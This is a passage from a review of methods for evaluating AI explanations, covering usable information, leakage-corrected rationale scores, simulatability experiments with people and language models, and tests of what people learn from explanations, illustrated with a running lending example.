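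Zhu and Rudzicz also examined what the scores correlate with. With two of three embeddings, overlap in wording and meaning between the input and ChatGPT's text accounted for 57% and 60% of the variation in relevance. Informativeness was harder to interpret, as another language model's ratings of the reasoning accounted for at most 21% of its variation. They report that ChatGPT's explanations trade some relevance for informativeness, but the correlations between the two scores were only −0.05 to −0.14.

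One of the highest informativeness scores went to an explanation of why a picture of an elderly man holding a cabinet does not show whether he has bought a new one. ChatGPT wrote that the man could be of any age, occupation or culture. This is irrelevant, but such noncommittal wording is probably typical of explanations for the neutral label and so reveals the label.

### What a limited reader can extract

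Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited skill. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with an enemy's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, but they are useless to someone who cannot decrypt them. The authors therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use:

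H_V(Y | E) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[E](Y) that any predictor f in V can achieve

I_V(E → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | E)

The term f[E](Y) is the probability that the predictor gives to the true outcome after seeing E, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can achieve without E. If V contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, it is usable information, also called V-information.

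Suppose the lender printed two random-looking digits, each 0 or 1, on every letter, and the digits matched if it had approved the application and differed if it had not. Together, the digits carry the full bit about the outcome. But a reader who can only weight the digits and add them learns nothing about the outcome, because neither digit alone helps predict it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same general point about readers limited to such linear predictors.

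Processing can never increase mutual information, but it can increase usable information. Examples are decrypting a message and restating a formula in plain words, the second of which is much of what people want from an explanation. Usable information is also easier to estimate. Researchers can train one model with the explanation and another without it, then compare their errors. Xu and colleagues prove that this estimate becomes accurate with enough data if the predictors in V are not too complex.

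However, usable information allows for a reader's limited abilities but not for lack of practice, because the definition uses the best predictor in V, which in practice means a model trained on thousands of examples. The lender's false and cryptic "reason 17" would count as fully usable, since even a very simple model soon learns that the number goes with refusals, but an applicant who receives one such letter has had no training.

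### Subtracting what merely restates the answer

A rationale can score well by repeating the answer. This form of label leakage also affects tests of whether explanations help people or models predict a system's output. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) tries to remove the problem by comparing each rationale with a "vacuous" one that only combines the question and the answer. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator.

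They train two language models to name the answer. One receives only the vacuous rationale b, and the other receives b together with the real rationale r. The score for a single case is

REV = log (probability of the answer given r and b) − log (probability of the answer given b)

Suppose the first model gives "refrigerator" a probability of 40%. If adding a sentence about cold slowing decay raises the probability to 80%, the rationale scores log₂ (0.8 / 0.4) = 1 bit. A rationale that leaves the probability unchanged scores 0, and one that supports a different answer and lowers it to 20% scores −1. The average score over many cases estimates the usable information in the rationale beyond the restatement.

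Chen and colleagues scored rationales from four sources on four datasets. For multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, from a dataset called ECQA, the averages were:

- 0.79 for rationales written by people
- 0.78 for those of a model that knew the right answer
- 0.58 for those of a model that chose an answer and then justified it
- 0.56 for those of a model that wrote the rationale first

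Crowdworkers who judged 230 of the questions ranked the four sources in the same order. Two older measures, which count how often a rationale leads a model to the right answer, reversed the last two sources and gave high scores to vacuous rationales. On e-SNLI, even the human rationales scored only 0.08, and Chen and colleagues note that most of them follow a template such as "A implies B".

A further test used 250 rationales written by the language model GPT-3. For 80% of them, REV was positive if people thought the rationale supported the answer and zero or negative if they didn't. But a high REV score doesn't mean that the answer is correct. When GPT-3 and another model, LaMDA, reasoned step by step before answering, GPT-3 was right 77% of the time and LaMDA 59%, yet their average REV scores were 0.92 and 0.99. Scores were also similar for right and wrong answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge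 that a rationale for a wrong answer can score well and that REV doesn't measure whether a rationale's statements are true.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, found a more basic fault in REV, which works only if the vacuous rationale leaves some doubt about the answer. In ECQA it does, because the model is given neither the question nor the options and must work out which part of the vacuous rationale is the answer. For yes-or-no questions, the vacuous rationale may give the answer away completely, leaving the real rationale nothing to add. The researchers scored several kinds of rationale for such questions with REV and with their own measure, RORA.

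| Rationale | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts, compiled by people | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts, followed by the answer | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| The answer alone | 0.147 | 0.038 |
| Question and answer combined | −0.005 | 0.043 |

REV gave its highest score to rationales that said only whether the answer was true or false, which it was designed not to do. Jiang and colleagues also report that a rationale that restates the question scores 0.436. They attribute this to REV hiding the question from the model, whereas a person judging a rationale has always read it.

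RORA compares the rationale with the question alone and tries to ignore words that leak the answer. A small model, too weak to follow the reasoning, first learns to guess the answer from the rationale, and the words it relies on are treated as probable leaks. Another model rewrites these words to suit each possible answer. The evaluating model then trains on all the versions together, with a penalty for relying on anything that changes between them. RORA's scores for individual rationales had a correlation of 0.36 with people's judgements of how much information the rationales added, compared with 0.05 for REV. This is a clear improvement, but the correlation is still modest, and the judges were told to ignore whether the rationales were factually correct.

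Researchers still use simpler versions. *Chart-RVR* (2025), which studies question answering about charts, measures how much a rationale raises a second model's log-probability of the right answer, without correcting for restatement. Even without this correction, ordinary step-by-step rationales lowered the log-probability. Other researchers have a language model evaluate the rationale. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) counts a rationale as informative if GPT-4o can list at least one new piece of information in it, and *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) has a model rate the new knowledge in a rationale from 1 to 5. These scores are easier to obtain, but they are a model's judgments and no longer measure a reduction in uncertainty.

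### Must a shorter explanation contain errors?

Longer explanations can carry more information. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.895 between average rationale length and usable information across seven datasets. But usable information is within 0.005 of zero for five of the datasets, so the correlation depends largely on the other two.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves results about the length of explanations. Rao treats the AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a second function g that imitates it. The length of a function is its Kolmogorov complexity K, the number of bits in the shortest computer program that computes it. The error of an explanation is the largest difference between f and g on any input.

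Under these definitions, an error-free explanation needs at least K(f) bits. If g is shorter than this by more than a fixed constant, it must differ from f on at least one input. Otherwise the program for g would also compute f and would be shorter than the shortest program for f, which is impossible. The worst-case error is therefore at least the smallest possible gap between an output of f and some other output.

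This result does not limit how often the explanation is wrong. Suppose the lender also refuses 100 former customers by name, out of a million applicants, although they meet both conditions. An explanation that gives only the two conditions is much shorter and is wrong for 0.01% of applicants, but its worst-case error is the maximum because it predicts approval for applicants the lender refuses. For numerical outputs such as a probability of default, two outputs can be arbitrarily close, so the guaranteed error shrinks to zero.

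Rao also considers a rule that randomly assigns yes or no to every possible input, and concludes that any explanation noticeably shorter than the full list of answers is wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. The proof's counting argument supports this only for explanations up to about 18% of the list's length. In any case, a useful model is far from random, since it has to find regularities to predict anything.

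Rao argues from these theorems that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. The proofs show that a sufficiently short imitation must be wrong somewhere, but an error in one case out of a million might well be negligible. They also apply only to explanations that predict the system's output for every input. Rao notes that an explanation that only has to hold near one input can be at least as accurate for the same length, and a letter about a single refusal does not imitate the model at all. Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed in general, so a regulator could not use it to check a particular system. It also measures the length of a program, and even a very short program can be hard to understand.

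### Bits about the output and bits about the rule

Once applicants read that they have been refused, they know the system's output, so the accompanying explanation gives them zero bits about it, however good the explanation is. The calculations above apply to someone who has the explanation but doesn't yet know the decision, a situation that is useful for testing but unusual in practice.

The applicant lacks information about the rule. If the limit on enquiries could be any number from 0 to 7, all equally likely, learning that it is 3 provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits, although the decision itself carries at most one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes this distinction for machine learning, where a single labelled example can provide many bits about the rule behind the labels if it eliminates enough alternatives. *The Query Channel* (2026) measures what it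 takes to identify the features that matter to a model. If a model uses three of 20 features and all 1,140 combinations are equally likely, identifying the three takes about 10.2 bits. An investigator who hides some features and sees only whether the model approves or refuses gains at most one bit per trial, so needs at least 11 trials.

Even information about the rule may be of no use to the person who receives it. Suppose the lender replaced its limit on enquiries with a condition on place of birth that 62.5% of applicants also met. Learning the result would still give 0.55 bits to a stranger and 0.76 to applicants who know whether their income passes. But an applicant who failed the new condition could never meet it, whereas one who failed the old limit could wait for enquiries to lapse.

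## Does an explanation let people predict what the system will do?

Researchers test simulatability, or how well people can predict a system's outputs, in two ways. In forward simulation, people study explanations of some decisions and then predict the system's output for new cases. In counterfactual simulation, they see one case with its output and explanation, then predict what the system would do if details of that case changed.

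People can guess some outputs correctly without any explanation, so researchers compare accuracy with and without one. Suppose, as before, that 80% of the lender's applicants have enough income and 62.5% have few enough enquiries, independently of each other. Someone who knows only that the lender approves half of all applicants will predict half the outcomes correctly. Someone who also knows the limit on enquiries, but not the income floor, will predict approval for everyone within the limit and rejection for everyone else. These predictions are correct for the 37.5% of applicants who exceed the limit and for 80% of the rest, or 0.375 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 87.5% of all applicants. Learning the limit adds 37.5 percentage points, and learning the income floor as well would add the remaining 12.5.

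### Testing people before and after

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed tests of both kinds to isolate what explanations add. Their forward test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 cases, each with the true answer and the model's prediction.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases, without looking back.
3. They studied the same 16 cases again, now with explanations.
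4. They predicted the model's output for the same new cases again.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw up to 32 cases with the model's predictions, and an altered version of each case. They predicted the model's output for the altered versions, first without explanations and then with explanations of the original predictions. Both tests measure how much participants' accuracy changed between the two rounds.

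Participants in the forward test never see explanations of the cases they have to predict, because many explanations include the model's output. The researchers also chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions. Without this balance, participants who ignored the models and gave the right answers would have seemed to understand them very well, because both models were usually right. One judged whether film reviews were positive, with 81% accuracy, and the other predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, with 83% accuracy.

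The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The researchers tested five kinds of explanation: LIME, a feature attribution method; a rule that is enough to produce the same prediction; a series of edits that changes the prediction; a similar past case; and a combination of all four. Only two results were statistically significant. LIME raised participants' accuracy on the income data by 11 points, from an average of 71%, and similar cases raised it by 10 points in counterfactual tests, from 63%. The combination gave no reliable gain, and participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which would help them.

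Even these two results are uncertain. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, grouping the same answers first by dataset and then by type of test. If explanations had no effect, about one in 20 comparisons would still pass the usual significance threshold by chance. They attribute any improvement to the explanations, but participants had also seen the material twice by the second round, and no group repeated the test without explanations to show the effect of practice. The experiment could also easily have missed useful effects, because most margins of error were around 10 points.

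A correct explanation may not help people predict what a system will do. In an example from one study, a model judged a review positive and, according to the explanation, the word "bittersweet" was enough for that prediction. An altered version of the review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes, so the explanation no longer applied. Participants could not tell from the explanation that the model would judge the altered version negative.

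### When the explanation gives away the answer

Rationales are harder to test, because a sentence that justifies an answer usually reveals it. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction for this problem, called label leakage. Their simulator, the person or program that predicts the system's answers, was a language model, T5. They count a rationale as leaking if the simulator can name the system's answer from the rationale alone, without the question. About 85% of the explanations that people had written for a set of everyday-knowledge questions leaked, as did 97% of those in e-SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs described earlier. The researchers want to know what else a rationale conveys, though they do not regard leakage as a fault in itself.

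They first measure how much each rationale improves the simulator's predictions over the question alone. They then average the improvement separately for leaking and non-leaking rationales, and give the two groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ × (average gain for leaking rationales + average gain for non-leaking rationales)

Suppose that 95 of 100 rationales leak and raise accuracy on their cases by 20 points, while the other five make no difference. The ordinary gain is 19 points and the LAS is 10.

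The correction can reverse which explanations score higher. On the everyday-knowledge questions, one system's rationales let the simulator predict 92.3% of its answers, compared with 90.1% for explanations written by people. After the correction, the system's rationales had an LAS of −1.3, while the human explanations had 14.7. Another system, which wrote a rationale for every possible answer before choosing one, had an LAS of 10.3 on these questions. On e-SNLI, its rationales scored 6.7 and human explanations scored 4.3, though the margins of error overlapped.

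However, LAS only partly removes the effect of leakage. In the example above, the leaking rationales still get credit for the 20 points, even if they only stated the answer. And because of the equal weighting, the 3% of human explanations in e-SNLI that do not leak determine half of the score. The later measures REV and RORA, covered in the previous section, are designed to address leakage within each rationale.

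To check whether T5 was a fair substitute for a person, three of the researchers made the predictions themselves for 600 cases. Their results correlated with T5's at 0.53 on which rationales leaked, but at only 0.29 on how much each rationale helped. Rationales that led T5 to a wrong prediction often did not mislead the researchers, who could also predict some answers from the question alone when T5 could not.

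### Language models' explanations of their own answers

A language model's explanation of an answer may help people predict the model's other answers even if the explanation is wrong about how the model reached that one. Three studies from 2026 test this and differ on how much such explanations help and which form works best.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) is the only one of the three papers with human participants. Each of the 28 participants saw GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They then predicted its answers to follow-up questions, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanation was either a chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before answering) or a justification written afterwards.

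With explanations, participants' accuracy in predicting the model's answers to follow-up questions rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. This is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that participants could apply to the follow-up question. Explanations could also mislead. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite the comparison as a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's answer.

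The researchers also had two language models make the predictions, for explanations by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. The weaker predictor improved by about 31 points on average and the stronger by about 15. These gains are not directly comparable with the human one because the participants had to guess every time, while the models could decline when the available information did not seem to settle the answer. On one type of follow-up question, the weaker model scored only 40.5% without explanations, worse than random guessing, which suggests that declining lowered its score. Part of its improvement may therefore have come from declining less often. The participants also became more willing to commit themselves, but their accuracy barely changed.

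*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a much larger study by Harry Mayne, Justin Singh Kang and colleagues, tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. A typical case describes a patient by about eight features, and the model answers whether the patient has heart disease. The second case in each pair usually comes from the same dataset and differs in at most two features, so it is realistic rather than an artificial edit. Five language models, four of them among the 18, were given the tested model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, with and without its explanation of the first answer.

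The researchers divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible, and call the result normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

In the lender example, learning the limit on enquiries raises accuracy from 50% to 87.5%. That is 37.5 of a possible 50 percentage points, so the NSG is 75%. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 35%. All 18 models had positive scores, ranging from 11% for the smallest, Qwen 3 0.6B, to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. Beyond a modest size, larger models did not consistently score higher.

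Results varied widely by subject. Across models, the NSG was 43% for predicting diabetes but 6% for moral dilemmas, where one model's explanations, those of Gemma 3 12B, made predictions worse (−30%). In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the second case wrong after reading it. This happened 5% to 15% of the time, depending on the model. Those figures include cases the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation, so they overstate how often explanations did harm.

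Mayne and colleagues tested whether the models draw on knowledge of themselves by replacing each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. The original explanations improved predictions more for every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own reasoning. But the replacements still provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so most of it came from information that another capable model could supply by justifying the same answer. Part of the benefit also came from correcting a bias in the predictors, which tended to predict that any change to the case would change the answer.

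*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared models' own explanations with feature attributions put into words. The models answered questions about a passage, or said that the passage did not contain the answer. For the attributions, software altered parts of the passage to find those that most affected the model's answer, and a template turned the result into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". GPT-5 mini then had to predict the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows the change in the percentage of answers it predicted exactly.

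| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by GPT-4o mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential words alone | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

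Rewording the attributions for fluency removed most of the gain from quoting a whole sentence. Adding the most influential words to the sentence also reduced the gain, by nearly half for two of the models, even though the predictor had lost no information. The scores evidently depend on how the predictor responds to an explanation's wording as well as on its content.

Chains of thought were by far the most useful explanations in the June study, but in the January study they were slightly less useful to the models making predictions than justifications written afterwards. Mayne and colleagues also found that the explanations a model gave its user were more useful than its chain of thought, which was over five times as long on average.

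The tasks probably explain much of this. When a model classifies a patient from a few features, a short explanation can name the features that mattered, while a long chain of thought may make them hard to find. In the June study, reasoning about one question could reveal how the model had read the passage, which helps predict its answer to the next. In one published example, the follow-up asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the model's reasoning already says that the passage does not mention that office, which comes close to label leakage. Llama's chains of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so most of their value was information about the passage rather than about Llama in particular.

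*From Plausible to Actionable (2026)* objects to tests of self-explanations in general because a language model can give different answers, and different explanations, when asked the same question twice. A truthful explanation of one answer may then fail to predict the next. Mayne and colleagues estimated the size of this problem by asking two models the same questions repeatedly. Always predicting each model's most common answer would give an NSG of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, while the explanations achieved about 35% for both. Inconsistent answers therefore account for only part of the shortfall.

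### Language models in place of people

Most of these results come from language models predicting other language models, mainly because this costs less than paying people. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ran 24,560 experimental settings for about $7 with GPT-4o mini making the predictions, while Hase and Bansal paid their participants $15 an hour for 39 tests. The evidence that models can stand in for people is mixed. *ConSim* cites earlier work in which models and people gave similar results, but in the January study a model's yes-or-no predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time.

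ConSim tests concept-based explanations of models that sort texts into classes, such as occupations or emotions. A mathematical method finds patterns in the model's internal activity. Each pattern becomes a concept, and the explanation describes it by the words that activate it most. In the test, the simulator first receives a description of the task and, in some versions, the concepts that matter for each class. It may then receive 20 example texts with the model's predictions and the concepts behind each one. Finally, it predicts the model's output for 20 new texts that come without explanations. Baseline versions of the test leave out the explanations entirely. Half of the texts are ones that the model classified wrongly.

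Accuracy varies with the dataset and the model, so the researchers compared methods only within identical settings. They ranked each method by how many rivals it beat or equalled in at least half of those settings. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which builds each text's representation by adding patterns together, ranked first. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis (ICA) also did well. Principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD), two standard ways of compressing data, did worse than giving no explanation.

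*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the experiment with different models and added attributions and rationales. It used four simulators with up to about 15 billion parameters: Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 4 12B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B. Concept explanations usually improved the accuracy of the first three by only one to three points. Rationales did not reliably improve any simulator's accuracy, and Llama did worse with most explanations than without them.

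The baselines were more revealing. Simulators that received only the task description and the names of the classes, with no examples or explanations, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Such scores are higher than they may seem. Let c be the share of the model's correct predictions that the simulator matches, and e the share of its errors. If half of the test texts are errors, then

score = (c + e) / 2

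A simulator that always gave the true answer would match all of the system's correct predictions and none of its errors, so it would score only 0.5. To score 0.7, the shares of correct predictions and errors that a simulator matches must add up to 1.4. Even if it matches every correct prediction, it has to match at least 40% of the errors. If it matches only 90% of the correct predictions, it has to match 50% of the errors.

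The simulator had no information about the model's typical mistakes, so it must have made many of the same ones independently. This is plausible for ambiguous texts, such as a biography that could describe either a physician or a surgeon, because two language models may lean towards the same wrong answer. Poché and colleagues suggest that the simulators mostly classified the texts themselves and paid little attention to the explanations. They call this a hypothesis because small gains could also mean the explanations contained little useful information.

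Several results support them. Adding examples or explanations usually left the simulators' predictions unchanged. On film reviews, where the true answer is usually obvious, simulators given only the class names chose the true answer more than 90% of the time but matched the model on only about half of the reviews. The quality of the concepts also seemed to make little difference. For dentists, SVD's main concept consisted of words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", listed in the explanation as evidence against the class, while a sparse autoencoder produced "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods had the same average score of 0.712 when the choice was between dentists, physicians and surgeons. Explicitly telling simulators to imitate the model, even where they disagreed with it, generally lowered the score.

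This may also explain why Mayne and colleagues measured larger gains. The models they tested were right only about 58% of the time on the tasks with known answers, so a predictor that relied on its own knowledge of the subject would often have failed to predict their answers. The September study also found the clearest gains on its hardest task, which was telling apart similar emotions such as anger and annoyance.

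### Why hiding the class names failed

The original ConSim researchers anticipated that simulators might solve the task themselves, so in some versions of the test they replaced the class names with labels such as Class_0 and Class_1. A simulator that recognises a surgeon's biography still has to work out which label means surgeon, and the researchers expected it to need the examples and explanations to do so.

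To test this safeguard, Poché and colleagues invented an explanation in which each concept is simply the name of a class. When the class names were visible, a prediction of "surgeon" was explained by the concept "surgeon", which helped no more than giving no explanation. When the names were hidden, the invented explanation beat every other concept method, by an average of 2 points over the best real one and 14 points over no explanation. It revealed what the labels meant, such as that Class_0 was surgeon, but not how the model chose between them. Knowing the labels' meanings let the simulator go back to classifying the texts itself.

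Removing the class names from the explanations would not solve the problem, because "Dentistry" and "teeth" identify the dentist class almost as clearly as "dentist" does. A good description of what the model looks for will often reveal the hidden label, so the score cannot separate the two kinds of information.

Poché and colleagues recommend that every such test include an explanation that only leaks the labels, to check whether the real explanations beat it. They also advise using more cases that the model gets wrong, since these show what is peculiar to the model, and choosing new or difficult tasks that simulators cannot already solve. They recommend repeating the tests often enough for stable estimates and using several simulators, preferably capable ones, with separate results for each. They also advise reporting the size of any improvement as well as its statistical significance.

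The replication roughly reproduced the original ranking. Sparse autoencoders, ICA and a variant of NMF again did better than no explanation, and PCA and SVD were again near the bottom. The replication did not test ordinary NMF, the original winner, because that method requires models whose internal values are never negative. Most of the difference between methods came from the versions with hidden class names, where leakage raises scores. With the names visible, sparse autoencoders still came first, but they led each of the other five methods by less than two points.

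The results did not support a ranking within the other forms of explanation. Among ten attribution methods, none of the 45 pairwise differences was statistically significant, and the two models that wrote rationales were also indistinguishable. The simulators did not use extended reasoning, and larger ones might make better use of explanations. But larger simulators might also be better at solving the tasks unaided. The strongest predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study were, and they gained only about 5 points from explanations, while the weaker ones gained 11 or 12.

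## How much do people learn from explanations, and does more detail help?

People can predict a system's outputs while looking at its explanations and still know little about the system afterwards. Researchers measure what people have learned by letting them use a system and its explanations, then testing them without either.

### Information Power

Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2025), in *How informative is your XAI?*, propose a score for these tests, which they call Information Power. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) Participants start out knowing nothing about the task. They practise it with an expert AI system, which tells them what it would do, and why, whenever they ask. They then perform the task without help and take a test on its rules. The researchers use novices so that they can credit the system with whatever participants know at the end.

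The researcher lists the features of the task, such as the temperature of a reactor, and counts the rules that concern each one. Each feature j also has a weight γⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. The score for one participant is

Information Power = a × Σ γⱼ × (rules learned about j ÷ all rules about j), over the features j

where a is the accuracy of the AI system, from 0 to 1. The system's score is the average over all participants.

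Suppose a system with an accuracy of 0.9 helps with a task that has two equally weighted features, one with four rules and the other with two. A participant who learns three of the four and one of the two scores

0.9 × (½ × ¾ + ½ × ½) = 0.9 × 0.625 = 0.5625

The weights are meant to reflect how hard each feature's rules are to learn. Equal weights are the simplest choice. Matarese, Rea and Sciutti (2023), in *How much informative is your XAI?*, planned instead to count how often participants needed the system's help with each feature, and to give more weight to the features that took more help. Changing the first feature's weight from 0.8 to 0.2 would lower the score of the participant above from 0.63 to 0.495. The count also depends on the explanations, because people will need more help with the temperature if the system explains it badly. Two systems could therefore get different weights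 for the same task.

The test covers the rules of the task, which may differ from the AI system's. Matarese and colleagues assume that a system that has mastered the task will act in line with the task's rules. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor, where a novice mainly wants to know how the reactor behaves. It wouldn't suit someone refused credit, who needs to know the lender's rule even if that rule predicts repayment poorly.

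*Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a test that is closer to the applicant's problem. Participants explore explanations of sample applicants' credit scores, then answer questions about the scoring system from memory. The questions include whether a higher value of some feature would raise or lower an applicant's score, which single change would bring the score to 50, and whether a feature is the most important one for all applicants. An explanation of one applicant's score isn't enough to answer the last question, so a confident "yes" suggests that the participant has read too much into it.

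Information Power also requires a system that answers questions and a task with fixed, well-defined rules. When people can't question the system, Matarese and colleagues recommend other measures, such as the Degree of Explainability.

### Learning to run a nuclear plant

Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2024), in *Let people fail!*, tried this kind of test on 55 people with a simulated nuclear power plant. A computer assisted 22 of them, a humanoid robot assisted another 22, and 11 worked alone. Participants were not told the goal, which was to produce as much energy as possible while keeping the plant stable. They had 30 minutes to discover it and learn how the plant behaved, and could take 12 actions, such as moving the reactor's rods or adding water. They then had 10 minutes to run the plant as well as they could, followed by a test with multiple-choice and open questions.

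The computer and the robot used the same decision tree, a set of branching yes-or-no conditions that leads to an action. If a participant asked why the assistant would add water, the assistant might reply that the water level in the steam generator was 25 or less. Some participants received standard explanations, which gave the most important condition that the assistant had not already mentioned. Others received tailored explanations, which gave the condition that distinguished the assistant's choice from the action the participant was about to take.

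The people who worked alone did significantly better on the test than three of the four assisted groups. Their advantage came from questions that described the state of the plant and asked what a certain action would do. The researchers had expected the assisted groups to learn more than the people working alone, and tailored explanations to teach more than standard ones, but neither happened.

| Assisted group | p-value for the whole test | p-value for "what would happen" questions |
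|---|---|---|
| Computer, standard explanations | .013 | .001 |
| Computer, tailored explanations | .02 | .001 |
| Robot, tailored explanations | .036 | .003 |
| Robot, standard explanations | Not significant | Not significant |

The paper's discussion identifies the computer group with tailored explanations as the exception, which contradicts its results. Tailored explanations did not improve test results, though people who received them from the computer made faster decisions.

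Each of the five groups had only about 11 people. An experiment comparing two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.25 standard deviations, which is very large. Tailored explanations could therefore have taught noticeably more than standard ones without the experiment detecting it. The advantage of working alone is better supported because it appeared in comparisons with three groups, but small experiments that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate its size. The computer groups took part in Germany and everyone else in Italy, so assignment to treatments was not entirely random. The German participants seemed to know slightly more about nuclear power beforehand, which makes their lower scores harder to attribute to existing differences between the groups.

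Those who worked alone also got more practice, which is a more serious complication. They took more actions in the 30 minutes than any assisted group, produced more energy and caused more breakdowns. This is partly because the others spent time listening to spoken answers, but those working alone were also faster than the others on steps where nobody asked anything. Matarese and colleagues think they felt freer to experiment without an expert beside them, and regard the breakdowns as a sign of exploration. The researchers acknowledge that the result might change if everyone had a fixed number of steps instead of a fixed time.

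For someone with half an hour to learn a task, trying things out seems to have worked better than consulting this assistant. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the suggestions, because all the assisted participants could ask for both and no group received suggestions alone. Having an expert to copy may have held people back, while the explanations helped a little or made no difference. In the 10-minute assessment, the assisted participants ran the plant about as well as the others, but they were worse at working out what would happen in a situation described on paper.

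Other research suggests that receiving the answer is what hinders learning. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) summarises three experiments in which people judged the nutrients in meals. They learned from an AI system's explanations when it made no recommendation, and from a correct explanation given after they had answered. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which participants who asked for AI help did worse once it was no longer available. Their progress depended more on how much reasoning they had done themselves than on how often they had asked, though people who find puzzles difficult may ask more and learn less.

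Trials of AI help in general, which did not isolate explanations, had similar results. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review, cites a trial of almost 1,000 high-school students. Those with unlimited access to a GPT-4-based tutor improved their practice grades by 48%, but scored 17% lower than the control group in an exam without it. In another trial cited in the review, 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help averaged about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without it.

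The harm is not universal. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which some of the gains from AI help lasted into a follow-up exercise without it, and no group did worse because of the earlier help. The researchers avoid calling these gains learning because the follow-up came immediately and did not require participants to apply the same skills to a new task.

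### Accuracy and the missing baseline

The formula for Information Power has two weaknesses. The first is that it multiplies by the system's accuracy. Suppose the lender's model predicts repayment correctly 80% of the time, and an applicant learns both of its conditions. The score is 0.8. If the lender switches to an equally simple rule that is right 95% of the time, and the applicant learns that one too, the score rises to 0.95, even though the explanations are no better and the applicant knows no more than before. For the same reason, explanations that reveal exactly how an inaccurate model works can never score well, although an inspector might value them most.

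Matarese and colleagues include accuracy in the score to reflect the quality of the system's advice, but the test results already reflect it. If bad advice leads a participant to believe a false rule about the reactor, that rule does not count as learned, and the participant's score falls. Multiplying by accuracy penalises the same fault twice. It would be clearer to report accuracy separately.

The other weakness is that the score has no baseline. Novices can learn by pressing buttons and watching what happens, so some of what they know at the end may not have come from the system. Suppose people working alone learn 70% of the rules, while those with a system of accuracy 0.9 learn 60%. The system's Information Power is 0.54, which looks fairly good, even though people learned less with it than without it. The nuclear-plant experiment suggests this can happen in practice.

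Subtracting what an unaided group learns would give this system −10 percentage points. The comparison group should receive the system's suggestions without the reasons, to isolate the effect of the explanations. Both groups would also need the same amount of practice, or the researchers would have to report how much each had.

### Nothing but the truth, and the whole truth

An explanation can add detail by covering more parts of the system or by describing one part more exactly. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) separated the two in an early experiment, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* They call an explanation sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it describes the whole system. If the lender's letter gives the correct limit on enquiries but leaves out the minimum income, it is sound but incomplete. If it covers both conditions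 but wrongly gives the limit as four, it is complete but not entirely sound.

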